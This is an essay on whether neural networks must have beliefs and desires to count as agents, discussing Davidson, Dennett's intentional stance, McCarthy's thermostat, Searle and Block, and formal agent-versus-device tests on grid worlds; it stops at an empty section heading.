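# Must a neural network have mental states to count as an agent?

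## Agents, mental states and the questions that must be kept apart

An agent is something that acts. A man who jumps into a lake acts, whereas falling in is something that merely happens to a man who slips. Philosophers have mostly explained this difference in terms of mental states. The man who jumped wanted to cool down and believed that the water was cold, but nothing the other man wanted or believed explains his fall.

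Computer scientists also call some programs agents, such as trading agents, game-playing agents and, more recently, AI agents that write code or book travel. Many of these programs are built around an artificial neural network, and it is far from clear that anything in a neural network counts as a belief or a desire. Does calling the network an agent imply that it has mental states? If so, must those states be inside the network, or is it enough that attributing them to the network explains what it does?

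In this debate, "mental state" mainly means a belief, desire or intention. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because each has a content that can be true or fulfilled. For example, a person can believe that it is raining and want the rain to stop. Conscious experience is a separate matter, since someone can accept that a machine has beliefs and still deny that it feels anything.

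### Neural networks and language models

An artificial neural network is a large calculation. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through layers of simple units to produce other numbers. A unit with inputs x₁ … xₙ multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and an adjustable number b, and applies a simple fixed function f to the total, giving the output f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The weights hold everything the network has retained from training, and they stay the same from one input to the next unless someone trains it further. The outputs of the units, called activations, change with every input and show how the network is processing it.

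Nobody writes the weights by hand. They usually start out random, and a training program adjusts them. In training by examples, the program feeds in an input for which it has the right output, measures the error, works out for each weight which small change would reduce that error, makes the changes and goes on to further examples. Training by reward has no right answers to copy. The network's outputs control something, perhaps a figure in a video game, and a scoring rule that engineers have chosen yields a number for how well things went. The program then shifts the weights so that outputs which led to high scores become more likely. (It is tempting to say that such a network wants the reward. But the reward is a number that the training program uses. It need not be among the network's inputs at all, and after training the network can run without it.)

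A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and software splits text into them before the network runs. To produce a reply, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then train it further, with examples and rewards, until its continuations read like a helpful assistant's replies.

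The model is the trained set of weights. An instance is that model running on one context, such as a conversation, and a single model can have thousands of instances at once. A language agent is a program that combines a language model with memory, planning steps and the means to act. The model outputs only tokens, and the surrounding program turns some of them into searches or payments.

### What people mean by "agent"

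Alvarez and Hyman's *Agents and their Actions* describes the loosest usage of "agent", in which an agent is anything or anyone that makes things happen. Oxygen is an agent in this sense because it rusts iron, and so is a cleaning agent. Every working neural network is one too, which implies nothing about whether it has a mind.

Engineers use "agent" a little more narrowly, for a system that receives percepts from an environment and acts on it. A percept may be a camera image or a line of text, and an action is any output that changes the environment. Müller, in *Philosophy of AI*, describes a more ambitious version, the rational agent, which perceives its surroundings, finds the available options and takes the one with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Utility and probability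 sound like desire and belief, but an engineer can write both down as numbers without asking whether they are desires or beliefs.

Minimal agency, the least demanding sense of agency that philosophers take seriously, is behaviour directed at outcomes. Calling something a minimal agent doesn't imply that it has beliefs or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider, whose purposeful activity is more than involuntary behaviour but less than intentional action. An intentional agent, by contrast, acts on beliefs and desires.

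A moral agent is one whose conduct can be morally right or wrong, and philosophers dispute whether it must also be open to blame. A toddler reaching for a biscuit is plausibly an intentional agent but not yet a moral one. Müller would require a moral agent to reflect on which goals to pursue, so a machine that only optimises an objective its engineers supplied would not qualify.

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and can bind that person, for instance by signing a contract. Having beliefs and desires does not make someone an agent in this sense, since an adult who has both still cannot sell a neighbour's house without authority.

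### The standard account of action

Most philosophical work on agency starts from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Someone who explains knocking a cup off a table by saying "I was startled" gives a cause, not a reason. Someone who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question altogether. Someone who answers "For no particular reason" accepts that the question applies but has little to say in reply.

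Her central example is a man working a pump. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and poisoning the people who live there, all at once. These all describe the same behaviour, but he may know what he is doing under some descriptions and not others, so an action is intentional only under a description. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* makes the same point with Oedipus, who with one blow intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father.

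Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, turned this into a test of agency: a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under at least one description. Suppose a man deliberately empties a cup of coffee that he thinks is tea. He empties the cup intentionally but does not spill the coffee intentionally. These are two descriptions of the same event, so spilling the coffee is his action. If someone else jogs his hand, the spill is not intentional under any description, and it is something that happens to him.

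In a 1963 essay that opens the collection, Davidson argued that what he called a primary reason makes an event intentional under a description. A primary reason consists of a pro attitude towards actions of some kind (wanting them, valuing them, feeling obliged to do them) and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler. The flipping and the alerting are the same event, but his reason explains it as flipping the switch and not as alerting the prowler.

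Davidson added that the primary reason for an action is its cause. A woman may have a good reason to take the train, such as the low fare, but take it only because she is afraid of flying. She has the first reason but does not act on it. Her action is sensible in light of both reasons, so describing it as sensible given her beliefs and wants does not show which one she acted on. Davidson saw no good way to explain what it means to act "because" of a reason without appealing to causation.

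Davidson himself showed that a belief and a desire can cause a movement without making it intentional. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they would have justified, but he did not let go intentionally. The belief and desire must cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls such deviant causal chains the most serious and persistent problem for the causal theory. The same problem applies to machines. A researcher who finds a belief-like state inside a network and shows that it affects the output has not yet shown that it does so in the way that reasons do.

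Many later philosophers, including Michael Bratman, hold that intentions are distinct mental states rather than combinations of belief and desire. This adds intentions to the list of mental states an agent needs.

### Narrow and broad agency

On Davidson's account, agency requires mental states by definition. An agent is whatever performs actions. An action is an event that is intentional under some description, and it is intentional only if a belief and a pro attitude caused it in the right way. So nothing without beliefs and pro attitudes is an agent. This argument doesn't depend on how neural networks work, but its reliance on a definition is also its weakness, because a biologist who thinks that bacteria act will reject the definition of action as too narrow.

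Anscombe's version requires less of an agent's inner workings. She argued that calling an action intentional does not attribute to it any extra feature that it had at the time, and O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls her approach "strikingly social". Anscombe still uses mental terms, since she holds that practical reasoning starts from something wanted, but those terms need not refer to an inner cause. She was also willing to speak of intention in animals, which cannot answer the question "Why?".

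Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, calls the standard account the narrow notion of agency and sets a broad notion beside it, which he takes from Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde. Their minimal agent meets three conditions:

- Individuality: it is distinct from its environment, and not merely because an observer draws the line there.
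- Interactional asymmetry: it is itself the source of changes in how it interacts with the environment.
- Normativity: it makes those changes in line with goals or norms of its own.

A single living cell can meet all of them.

Longin then applies both notions to three kinds of AI system: those that follow rules written by a programmer, those that learn (including neural networks), and hybrids. Under the narrow notion, none of them is an agent, because none has states that are about the world independently of how people interpret them. Under the broad notion, all of them are agents, because each is distinguishable from its surroundings, uses computing resources to change them, and has a goal such as reducing error or increasing reward. Since neither notion distinguishes among these systems, Longin proposes that agency comes in degrees. He suggests an intermediate level for systems that can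 track where they encountered an object and what others' movements are aimed at, without having full beliefs.

Both conclusions about machines are too hasty. Longin's normativity condition requires a system to generate its own norms. He then says that AI systems meet it "trivially" because people programmed them to fulfil some goal, but the condition seemed to exclude goals installed by a programmer. Barandiaran and his colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they tie minimal agency to metabolic self-maintenance, which bacteria have and computers lack. Without that tie, minimal agency requires only behaviour directed at outcomes, and machines can qualify.

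The argument for the narrow verdict also has a gap. Longin argues that human developers put the meaning into a machine's states from outside. That is fair for a system whose rules somebody wrote. But the developers of a neural network supply a learning procedure and a training environment, and Longin says that such systems develop internal representations of the world. Knowing who wrote the code does not settle whether those representations amount to beliefs.

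The two notions are compatible if we treat the standard theory as an account of intentional agency, one central kind, and allow for simpler kinds that need no mental representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes this view. The drawback is that a listener then learns little from the word "agent" alone.

### Four questions about a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot carries groceries along the pavement, using a neural network to turn camera images into steering commands. A skip blocks its way to number 40, so the robot goes round by the next street and arrives there. A bystander says that it wanted to get to number 40 and thought the pavement was blocked.

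The robot doesn't need mental states to be an agent in the engineer's sense, because it takes in images and puts out steering commands. It doesn't need them for minimal agency either, since finding another route to the same door is a fair example of behaviour directed at an outcome. It must have them to be an intentional agent, but only because that is what the phrase means, and we still have to find out whether it does have them.

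Whether people must ascribe mental states to the robot to treat it as an agent is a separate question from whether it must have them to be one. To ascribe a belief to the robot is to say or assume that it has the belief, and it may not. The bystander may have no easier way to guess which way the robot will turn than to ascribe beliefs to it. The engineer who built it also treats it as an agent, but she can use the route map and the steering software instead. If the bystander has to talk about beliefs, the reason may be that he knows so little about the robot. A robot could also have beliefs that nobody ever mentions.

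Another question is whether the bystander's remark could be false, since an ascription that fits whatever the robot might do gives no information about the robot. People say that a car doesn't want to start, and no discovery about the car would make them take it back. The remark about the robot seems easier to refute. Suppose the company sends all its robots round by the next street on Tuesdays, and this was a Tuesday. Then the skip made no difference, and it is false that the robot turned because it thought the pavement was blocked. One could check by removing the skip and watching whether the robot still turns.

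The last question is whether the ascription rests on inner structure or on behaviour. Two robots might behave so alike on the street that nobody could tell them apart, even though the network in one keeps something like a map and updates it when a skip appears, while the other runs on a list that pairs every possible sequence of camera images with a steering command. If only behaviour counts, either both robots believe that the pavement is blocked or neither does, but if inner structure counts, the robot with the map may have the belief while the other lacks it. Müller finds the same choice in Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which is enough only for those who think that intelligence just is intelligent behaviour. An ascription based on behaviour can still be wrong, since the Tuesday rule would mislead the bystander on either view.

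Two views answer this last question in opposite ways. Interpretivism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Its best-known source is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as rational and ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

Representationalism is the view that having a belief or desire requires an inner state that carries its content and plays the right part in producing behaviour. On this view, for the robot to believe that the pavement is blocked, it must have an inner state with that content, and the state must help cause the turn.

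According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the standard theory of action lean towards the view that mental states are inner states of this kind, which makes it far from obvious that any artificial system is an intentional agent. There is no obvious obstacle to counting an artificial system as an intentional agent if we follow Dennett instead.

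## A thermostat and a chess program: ascribing beliefs because it helps prediction

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that even a thermostat could have beliefs. The thermostat in his *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He gave it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on or about its own beliefs. Nor did he think it understood the concept "too cold", which is only our label for one of its states.

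McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair or improve it. The thermostat meets the first condition and only just meets the second. If I hear that Anna thinks the room is too cold, I learn that she has registered a low temperature and will probably do something about it if she can. I learn much the same about a thermostat if I hear that it thinks the room is too cold. But anyone can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. McCarthy admitted this, and said that he insisted on the example partly to provoke people who think that talk of machine beliefs is just sloppy. He did see a small benefit, which is that the three beliefs fit all thermostats, however they measure temperature.

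Ascribing beliefs becomes more useful when several devices work together. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he could state two hypotheses before anyone inspected the equipment. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or perhaps the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Both hypotheses were wrong, and the plumber found a stuck valve. Similarly, if a shared computer won't run someone's program, an engineer can ask whether the system believes that this user has just had a turn or that his quota has run out. She can often test these hypotheses while knowing very little about the code.

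McCarthy thought ascribing beliefs could help even someone who had the complete program. We usually cannot observe a program's state at a given moment, and a full simulation of the program and its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. Ascribing beliefs may also yield general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations would. These reasons all concern the limits of what people can find out and calculate. He thought ascribing mental states was perhaps never logically required, even for human beings.

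McCarthy limited which beliefs people can ascribe to a machine by judging a whole set of ascriptions at once. Let B(s, p) mean that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. A good B gives the machine beliefs that are mostly consistent, include some of their own obvious consequences, and change sensibly as information comes in. It also makes the machine's behaviour look like a reasonable way of reaching its goals. If two versions account for the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so a stone gets no beliefs. A machine believes p in a given state only if it does so under every reasonably good B. McCarthy compared this to breaking a code, where a reasonably long message almost never has two sensible decipherings.

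This is a compromise between inner structure and behaviour. B assigns beliefs to internal states, so behaviour alone doesn't determine what the machine believes. But the machine need not contain anything that looks like a sentence, and one B is better than another largely because it helps us make more sense of what the machine does.

### One chess move, predicted three ways

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) focused on prediction. His main example was a chess computer and the strategies, or stances, that an opponent could use to predict its next move. Suppose the opponent uses a knight as bait, leaving it where the computer can take it. If the computer does, she will win a rook a few moves later, so she wants to predict whether it will.

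She could adopt the physical stance, recording the physical state of every component and using the laws of physics to work out which move appears on the screen. This would work in principle, but no human could do it. The physical stance is mostly useful for predicting breakdowns. For example, she doesn't need to know the rules of chess to predict that an unplugged computer won't make a move.

She could also get hold of the program and adopt the design stance, which means assuming that each part will do what its designers meant it to. Suppose the program tries out every line of play several moves deep, counts 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook, and picks the move with the best result against good replies. She can follow these instructions by hand. Taking the knight gains 3 points and then loses 5, for a total of −2, while a quiet move elsewhere scores 0. So she can predict, without knowing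 what the computer's chips are made of, that it will leave the knight alone.

From the intentional stance, she can predict the computer's move without knowing its physics or its program. She treats the computer as rational and asks what information and goals it has. It has the positions of all the pieces and the rules of chess, and its goals are to win and, to that end, to keep its valuable pieces. Declining the knight is the most reasonable move, so she predicts that the computer will decline it.

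The intentional stance takes the least work of the three and is also the riskiest. A design-stance prediction fails if a component breaks. An intentional prediction can fail for that reason or because the program plays badly. If the program looks only two moves ahead and the trap takes four, it will take the knight. The player can then revise her ascription (it didn't know about the rook) and set a deeper trap next time. Even against a good program, she can rarely predict the exact move. In a footnote to his later essay on patterns, Dennett estimated that the intentional stance can usually rule out only about ninety per cent of the legal moves.

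That was enough for Dennett, because the best chess computers of 1971 had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. He thought people should choose a stance to suit their task. An opponent needs the intentional stance, someone redesigning the program needs the design stance, and a repairman needs the physical stance. McCarthy broadly agreed but thought Dennett had credited the programs with too much. He said they had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. No program of the time could represent the thought that Black has a weak pawn and that White might cramp Black's position by attacking it.

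In 1971 Dennett avoided the question of whether the computer really believes anything. He defined an intentional system only as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Calling these "belief-analogues" instead would not change the predictions. David Chalmers's more recent term "quasi-belief" leaves the question open in a similar way. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made a much bolder claim. He argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. This later, interpretivist claim is the one that needs defending.

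### How much a thermostat would need

Dennett thought that a thermostat's beliefs differ from a person's only in degree, but that the difference is very large. The two seem alike if the only requirement for having beliefs is that ascribing them helps prediction, but he first argued that the thermostat lacks most of the beliefs ascribed to it. Nothing in its control box is specifically about temperature. A heating engineer could connect the same box to a float and a valve to regulate the water in a tank, or to something else to regulate the speed of a train. At most, the box believes that something is too F or too G, and F means "cold" only because the box is connected to a heat sensor and a boiler.

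He then imagined giving the thermostat a kind of eye that could pick out people huddled and shivering, and a kind of ear so that they could tell it how cold they were. It would also have some geographical information, so that if it learned it was in Winnipeg in December, it could conclude that it was probably somewhere cold. Besides throwing a switch, it would choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the draught-proofing. Each of its belief-like states could then follow from several kinds of evidence and lead to several kinds of action.

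Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. This thermostat wouldn't work on a water tank, which has no shivering occupants and needs no fuel dealer. Dennett thought that with enough additions we would reach a device whose states have only one interpretation that works in practice, though in principle there could always be another. At that point we say it has beliefs about heat and about this very room, because we can't think of anywhere else it would work. He didn't think a mere mechanism turned into a believer at any particular step.

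So Dennett's view concerns a system's interior as well as its behaviour. A device this versatile must be complicated inside, and he was happy to call some of its inner states representations. But while a representationalist needs to find the inner representation before accepting that there is a belief, Dennett thought we first discover that the intentional strategy works on something and then try to interpret its inner states as representations. On his view, a state counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating the system's behaviour.

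### Why the pattern might be real

An obvious worry is that this makes beliefs merely an aid for people who can't do the physics. Dennett discussed a version he credited to the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians are so clever that they can predict everything we do by tracking particles, much as a good engineer can predict a thermostat. If they don't need to ascribe beliefs to us, do we have none from their point of view?

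Dennett replied that Martians who see only particles would miss something. Suppose they predict every finger movement and vocal cord vibration of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. A vast number of other movements would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians wouldn't see that all of them are ways of ordering 500 shares. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

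Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. His examples are rectangles of 900 dots, each in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, forming thick vertical bars, and a computer then changed some of the dots at random. Listing every dot in one of these pictures takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, it is shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions.

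Information theory shows how many dots can be wrong before the pattern of bars is lost. If a fraction q of the dots is wrong at random, recording the errors takes at least about 900 × H(q) bits on average, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). This is about 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 when 25% are, so describing the bars still saves space. At 50% it is the full 900 bits, so the description saves nothing and no pattern is left, even though the same program drew the picture.

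Dennett applied this to chess using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off or stays off. That rule is the whole physics of this world, and nothing in it is hidden or uncertain. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells that plays chess against itself. To predict its next move from the physics, an observer would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who knows that it plays chess can instead work out White's best move, and will often be right. Treating the computer as a chess player therefore makes prediction much easier, even for someone who knows the physics completely.

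Dennett also distinguished the pattern in behaviour from any pattern in the brain. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of a "language of thought", held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them. Dennett thought that brains would probably turn out to contain some version of these structures, and that this would help explain how they produce the pattern, but that the pattern could exist without them. Many small processes might together produce roughly rational behaviour without any of them corresponding to a particular belief.

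A drawback of this view is that two people can find different patterns in the same noisy data and both make money betting on what comes next. Similarly, two sets of beliefs might predict a person about equally well, and Dennett accepted that there may then be no fact about which set the person really has. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) objects that it is unclear how much realism this leaves, and proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to do the interpreting.

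I would add that compression shows that a pattern is real, but not that it is a pattern of belief. Tide tables are far shorter than a full record of the sea's height, yet nobody concludes from this that the sea has desires. Ascribing beliefs and desires to a system has to predict its behavior better than a plain description of the regularity does, and for a tide or a thermostat it doesn't. Other researchers have since tried to make that comparison mathematical.

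### The lectern, the thermostat and the very long list

Dennett raised the objection that his view makes everything a believer. On that view, the lectern he was speaking from could count as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The intentional stance correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put.

Dennett's answer was that ascribing beliefs to a lectern doesn't help us predict what it will do. We already knew that it would stay put, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. If it had been on wheels and rolled away, we could have said that it wanted to travel. Ascribing beliefs to a mouse or a chess computer gives us new predictions, and some of them turn out to be wrong. This seems to me a good answer, and McCarthy's preference for economical ascriptions leads to the same conclusion.

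The thermostat is a harder case. The Martians who ignored our beliefs were supposed to be missing a pattern, but it is hard to see what an engineer misses if she says only that the device turns the heating on when the room is cold. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a "unity condition" that helps here. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just these behaviours, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will get it" does. A simple thermostat's behaviour has no such variety, since one mechanism accounts for every movement of the switch. There is a much better case for ascribing beliefs to the enriched thermostat, which might respond to cold by turning on the boiler, ordering fuel or sealing a window.

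The philosopher John Searle thought it was ridiculous to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage from his *Minds, Brains, and Science* in which he calls McCarthy's claim his favourite in the literature of exaggerated claims for computers. Searle says he once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy named three, the last being "it's just right in here".

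This is a weak argument, since McCarthy had already published the same three beliefs with his reasons for them. But Searle also had a serious argument, the Chinese room, in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules for matching shapes and passes out shapes that are excellent answers. He does everything a computer running the same program would do, and he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. If he is right, the argument counts against the chess computer and the enriched thermostat as much as the simple one, because more senses and rules only give the man more shapes to handle.

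An interpretivist can reply to Searle that the man is one part of a system, and the system may have beliefs that he lacks, just as a person has beliefs that no single brain cell has. Searle would not accept this, and they would then disagree about what real belief requires beyond the right pattern of behaviour. I don't think the thermostat helps to settle that, because it is so simple that people who otherwise disagree can agree that it has no beliefs worth mentioning. McCarthy thought its beliefs barely worth ascribing, and Dennett called it about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention.

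Ned Block's objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) is more serious, because his machine behaves as well as a person. He imagines a team of programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour and store them all in a machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When she replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. It can go on for an hour without saying anything stupid. But it only looks up its replies, and Block concluded that it has no more intelligence than a toaster and that any intelligence in the answers belongs to the programmers.

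The intentional stance works very well on this machine. If the interrogator tells it that her dog has died, she can predict that it will not ask how the dog is. So if having beliefs is just being predictable in this way, the machine has beliefs. The same problem arose with the delivery robot that had a list of steering commands for every sequence of images.

The usual reply is that nobody could build such a thing. Suppose the interrogator types thirty remarks in the hour and has a thousand sensible choices each time. The list must cover 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, which is more than the about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Dennett similarly argued that adding a little more flexibility to a system tends to multiply its inner complexity, and that a finite brain can cope only by representing things efficiently. In the actual world, then, anything that converses well for an hour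 must be doing something cleverer than looking up answers in a complete list.

Because the list is physically impossible, we needn't worry that a real machine secretly works like Block's, and good behaviour remains strong evidence of a mind, though only evidence. The impossibility doesn't rescue the interpretivist definition, because interpretivism is a claim about what belief is, and a coherent case can refute such a claim even if it is physically impossible. An interpretivist can insist that the machine does have beliefs, which few people will accept, or add a condition about how the behaviour is produced, which concedes part of what representationalists say.

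### Explanation as evidence

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) uses the intentional stance this way. If the best explanation of a system treats it as an intentional agent, that is evidence that it is one, but does not make it one. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but does not give them the ability. List also compares agency to gravity, which we take to be real because it explains so much. On this view, Block's machine provides misleading evidence of agency, and someone who opened it up and found the list would have a reason to change her mind.

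But if explanation is only evidence, it must be evidence of something. List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. This is closer to representationalism than Dennett's definition, and it allows a system to have beliefs even if nobody has found it useful to ascribe them.

His main subject is free will, for which he sets three conditions: the system must be an intentional agent, have alternative possibilities to choose from, and have causal control over what it does. He does not list consciousness among them. Something could be an intentional agent and still lack free will because it fails one of the other two conditions.

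List argues that a computer running a deterministic program could meet the second condition, even though its exact state at one moment settles what it does next, because what is possible depends on the level of description. The state of every circuit leaves the chess computer only one move. But many different circuit states fit the same board position and general account of what the computer is trying to do, and some of them lead to different moves, so at that level of description several moves may be open to it. When we explain a choice by someone's reasons, we already assume that they had options, just as a political scientist explaining a vote assumes that the voter could have picked another party. If the best explanation is at this level, List thinks we should ask about alternatives at this level too.

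Causal control requires the system's intentional states to be what he calls difference-making causes of its actions. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two things are true:

- Without that state, the agent would not have performed the action.
- In other similar circumstances with that state, the agent would also have performed it.

List's example is raising his hand to vote "yes" in a committee. Without the intention to vote yes, he would have kept his hand down, and with the same intention in a slightly different situation, he would still have raised it. Whether he raised his hand depended less on the exact state of all his brain cells. If one cell had fired a moment later, that state would have been different, but his hand would still have gone up.

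The test works on the chess computer too. Suppose its search has produced a state representing that taking the knight loses a rook. An engineer can delete that result and see whether the computer now takes the knight. She can also set the same trap in a slightly different position and see whether it declines again. If it takes the knight in the first case and declines in the second, the representation caused it to decline. McCarthy had suggested a similar test, which would call an output deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different.

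Passing the test doesn't make an action intentional. Davidson's unnerved climber could pass it if he is so nervous that the same thought would loosen his grip on any similar rope, even though he did not let go on purpose.

List does not ascribe free will to either the thermostat or the chess computer. We can describe the chess computer as a system that moves from each position to exactly one next position according to a fixed rule, without mentioning choices or goals. He thinks this explains the computer about as well as treating it as an agent does, and may even be simpler, so we should not ascribe choices or goals to it. He thinks we should ascribe free will to a system only when treating it as a choice-making agent is clearly the better explanation, which may be the case for an AI system so complex that other explanations are not practical.

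I am not sure the chess computer can be dismissed so easily. Dennett chose it because nobody could manage the other kind of explanation. The obvious statement of the fixed rule is that the computer makes whichever move scores best by its objective function, which is very close to saying that it has a goal. List acknowledges this in a footnote. Whether an explanation is "not practical" also depends on who is giving it. This is a serious problem if explanation defines agency, because two people with different skills would then be right to disagree about whether the same machine is an agent. If explanation is only evidence of agency, they may just have different evidence. An engineer who reads the source code may lose her best reason for thinking the machine is an agent, even though the machine hasn't changed.

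## An object moving on a grid: formal tests for agents

Several researchers have tried to calculate whether a system is better explained as an agent. They mostly use a toy world, a grid where one object moves a cell at a time, because it is easy to count everything that might happen. Their tests could in principle also apply to neural networks, since the tests don't require knowing what the moving object is made of.

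### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system that takes in observations and puts out actions. A device description gives a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description names something the system optimises, and the observer then works out which actions would best achieve it.

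The observer doesn't know in advance which rule or which goal to try, so she lists all the candidates and gives each a weight for how plausible it is beforehand. Let M_d be the probability of the observed actions if the system is a device, averaged over the listed rules according to their weights, and let M_g be the same average over the listed goals. If she starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

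P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

A long list of goals has a drawback, because each goal then gets a small weight. The candidate agents can make mistakes. Each takes one of the best moves for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averages over values of ε.

In the experiments, a triangle moved among walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to the kind of cell in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or more than 10¹⁴, such rules without any randomness. An agent had one of four goals, one for each balloon. The scores for six paths were:

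| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Each score is the natural logarithm of the path's probability, with the minus sign dropped. A lower score is better, and each point lower means the path is about 2.7 times as probable. So the straight path to the balloon is over 900 times more probable if the triangle is an agent. The simple rule explains the path of the triangle that turns at walls far better than a desire to avoid them does, though an onlooker might attribute that desire to it. For the random path, the device description has a probability of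 92%, though neither description explains the path well.

The fifth path shows how much the result depends on the lists. Its agent score of 30.3 comes from a version of the test that allows agents to change their goals along the way. If agents can't change their goals, the score is 92.1 and the triangle counts as a device.

In this test, an agent description ascribes a goal to the triangle, and beliefs only in a thin sense, while a device description ascribes neither. The beliefs are thin because each candidate agent plans with a correct map and can't be mistaken about where anything is, though the general theory lets an agent start out uncertain about its surroundings and learn.

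Orseau and colleagues also discuss the neural network in the Go program AlphaGo that can pick good moves without searching ahead. A device description would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. They think such a network may strongly invite the intentional stance even though it only reacts to the current board.

### An invented example

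The following case is invented, with numbers small enough to check. An object starts in the bottom left-hand corner of a 7 by 7 grid and moves six cells to the right, where there is food at the wall. If it chose among the four directions at random, this path would have a probability of (1/4)⁶, or about 0.0002. Suppose instead that it is an agent whose goal may be any of the 49 cells, and that it moves towards its goal with probability 0.9. Counting only the food cell, the path has a probability of about 0.9⁶/49, or 0.011. That is some 44 times more than chance. (Other goals would raise the figure a little, but not enough to change what follows.)

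Six moves in the same direction are better evidence for a simple device than for an agent. If a device picks one of the four directions at random and keeps to it with probability 0.9 at each move, the path has a probability of 0.9⁶/4, or 0.13. For an agent that has one of 49 possible goals and moves toward it equally reliably, the probability is 0.9⁶/49, or 0.011. The path is about 12 times more probable for the device only because there are fewer directions than goals, since the right direction and the right goal predict the path equally well.

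A wall can reverse this. Suppose a wall fills the five cells between the object and the food, and the object moves up one cell, right six and down one. The probability of this path is 0.9⁸/49, or about 0.009, for the agent. The device has to make two moves in directions it rarely takes, each with a probability of 1/30, so the probability for the device is 0.9⁶ × (1/30)²/4, or about 0.00015. The path is therefore about 60 times more probable for the agent than for the device.

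But a device that keeps the wall on its right would take the same detour. If we add two wall-following rules, one for each side, to the four directions, the device's figure rises to about 0.9⁸/6, which puts it ahead again by a factor of 8. To tell the wall-follower from the agent, an observer could move the food to the top left corner. The wall-follower would repeat its old route, while the agent would go straight up.

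### How goal-directed is a mouse?

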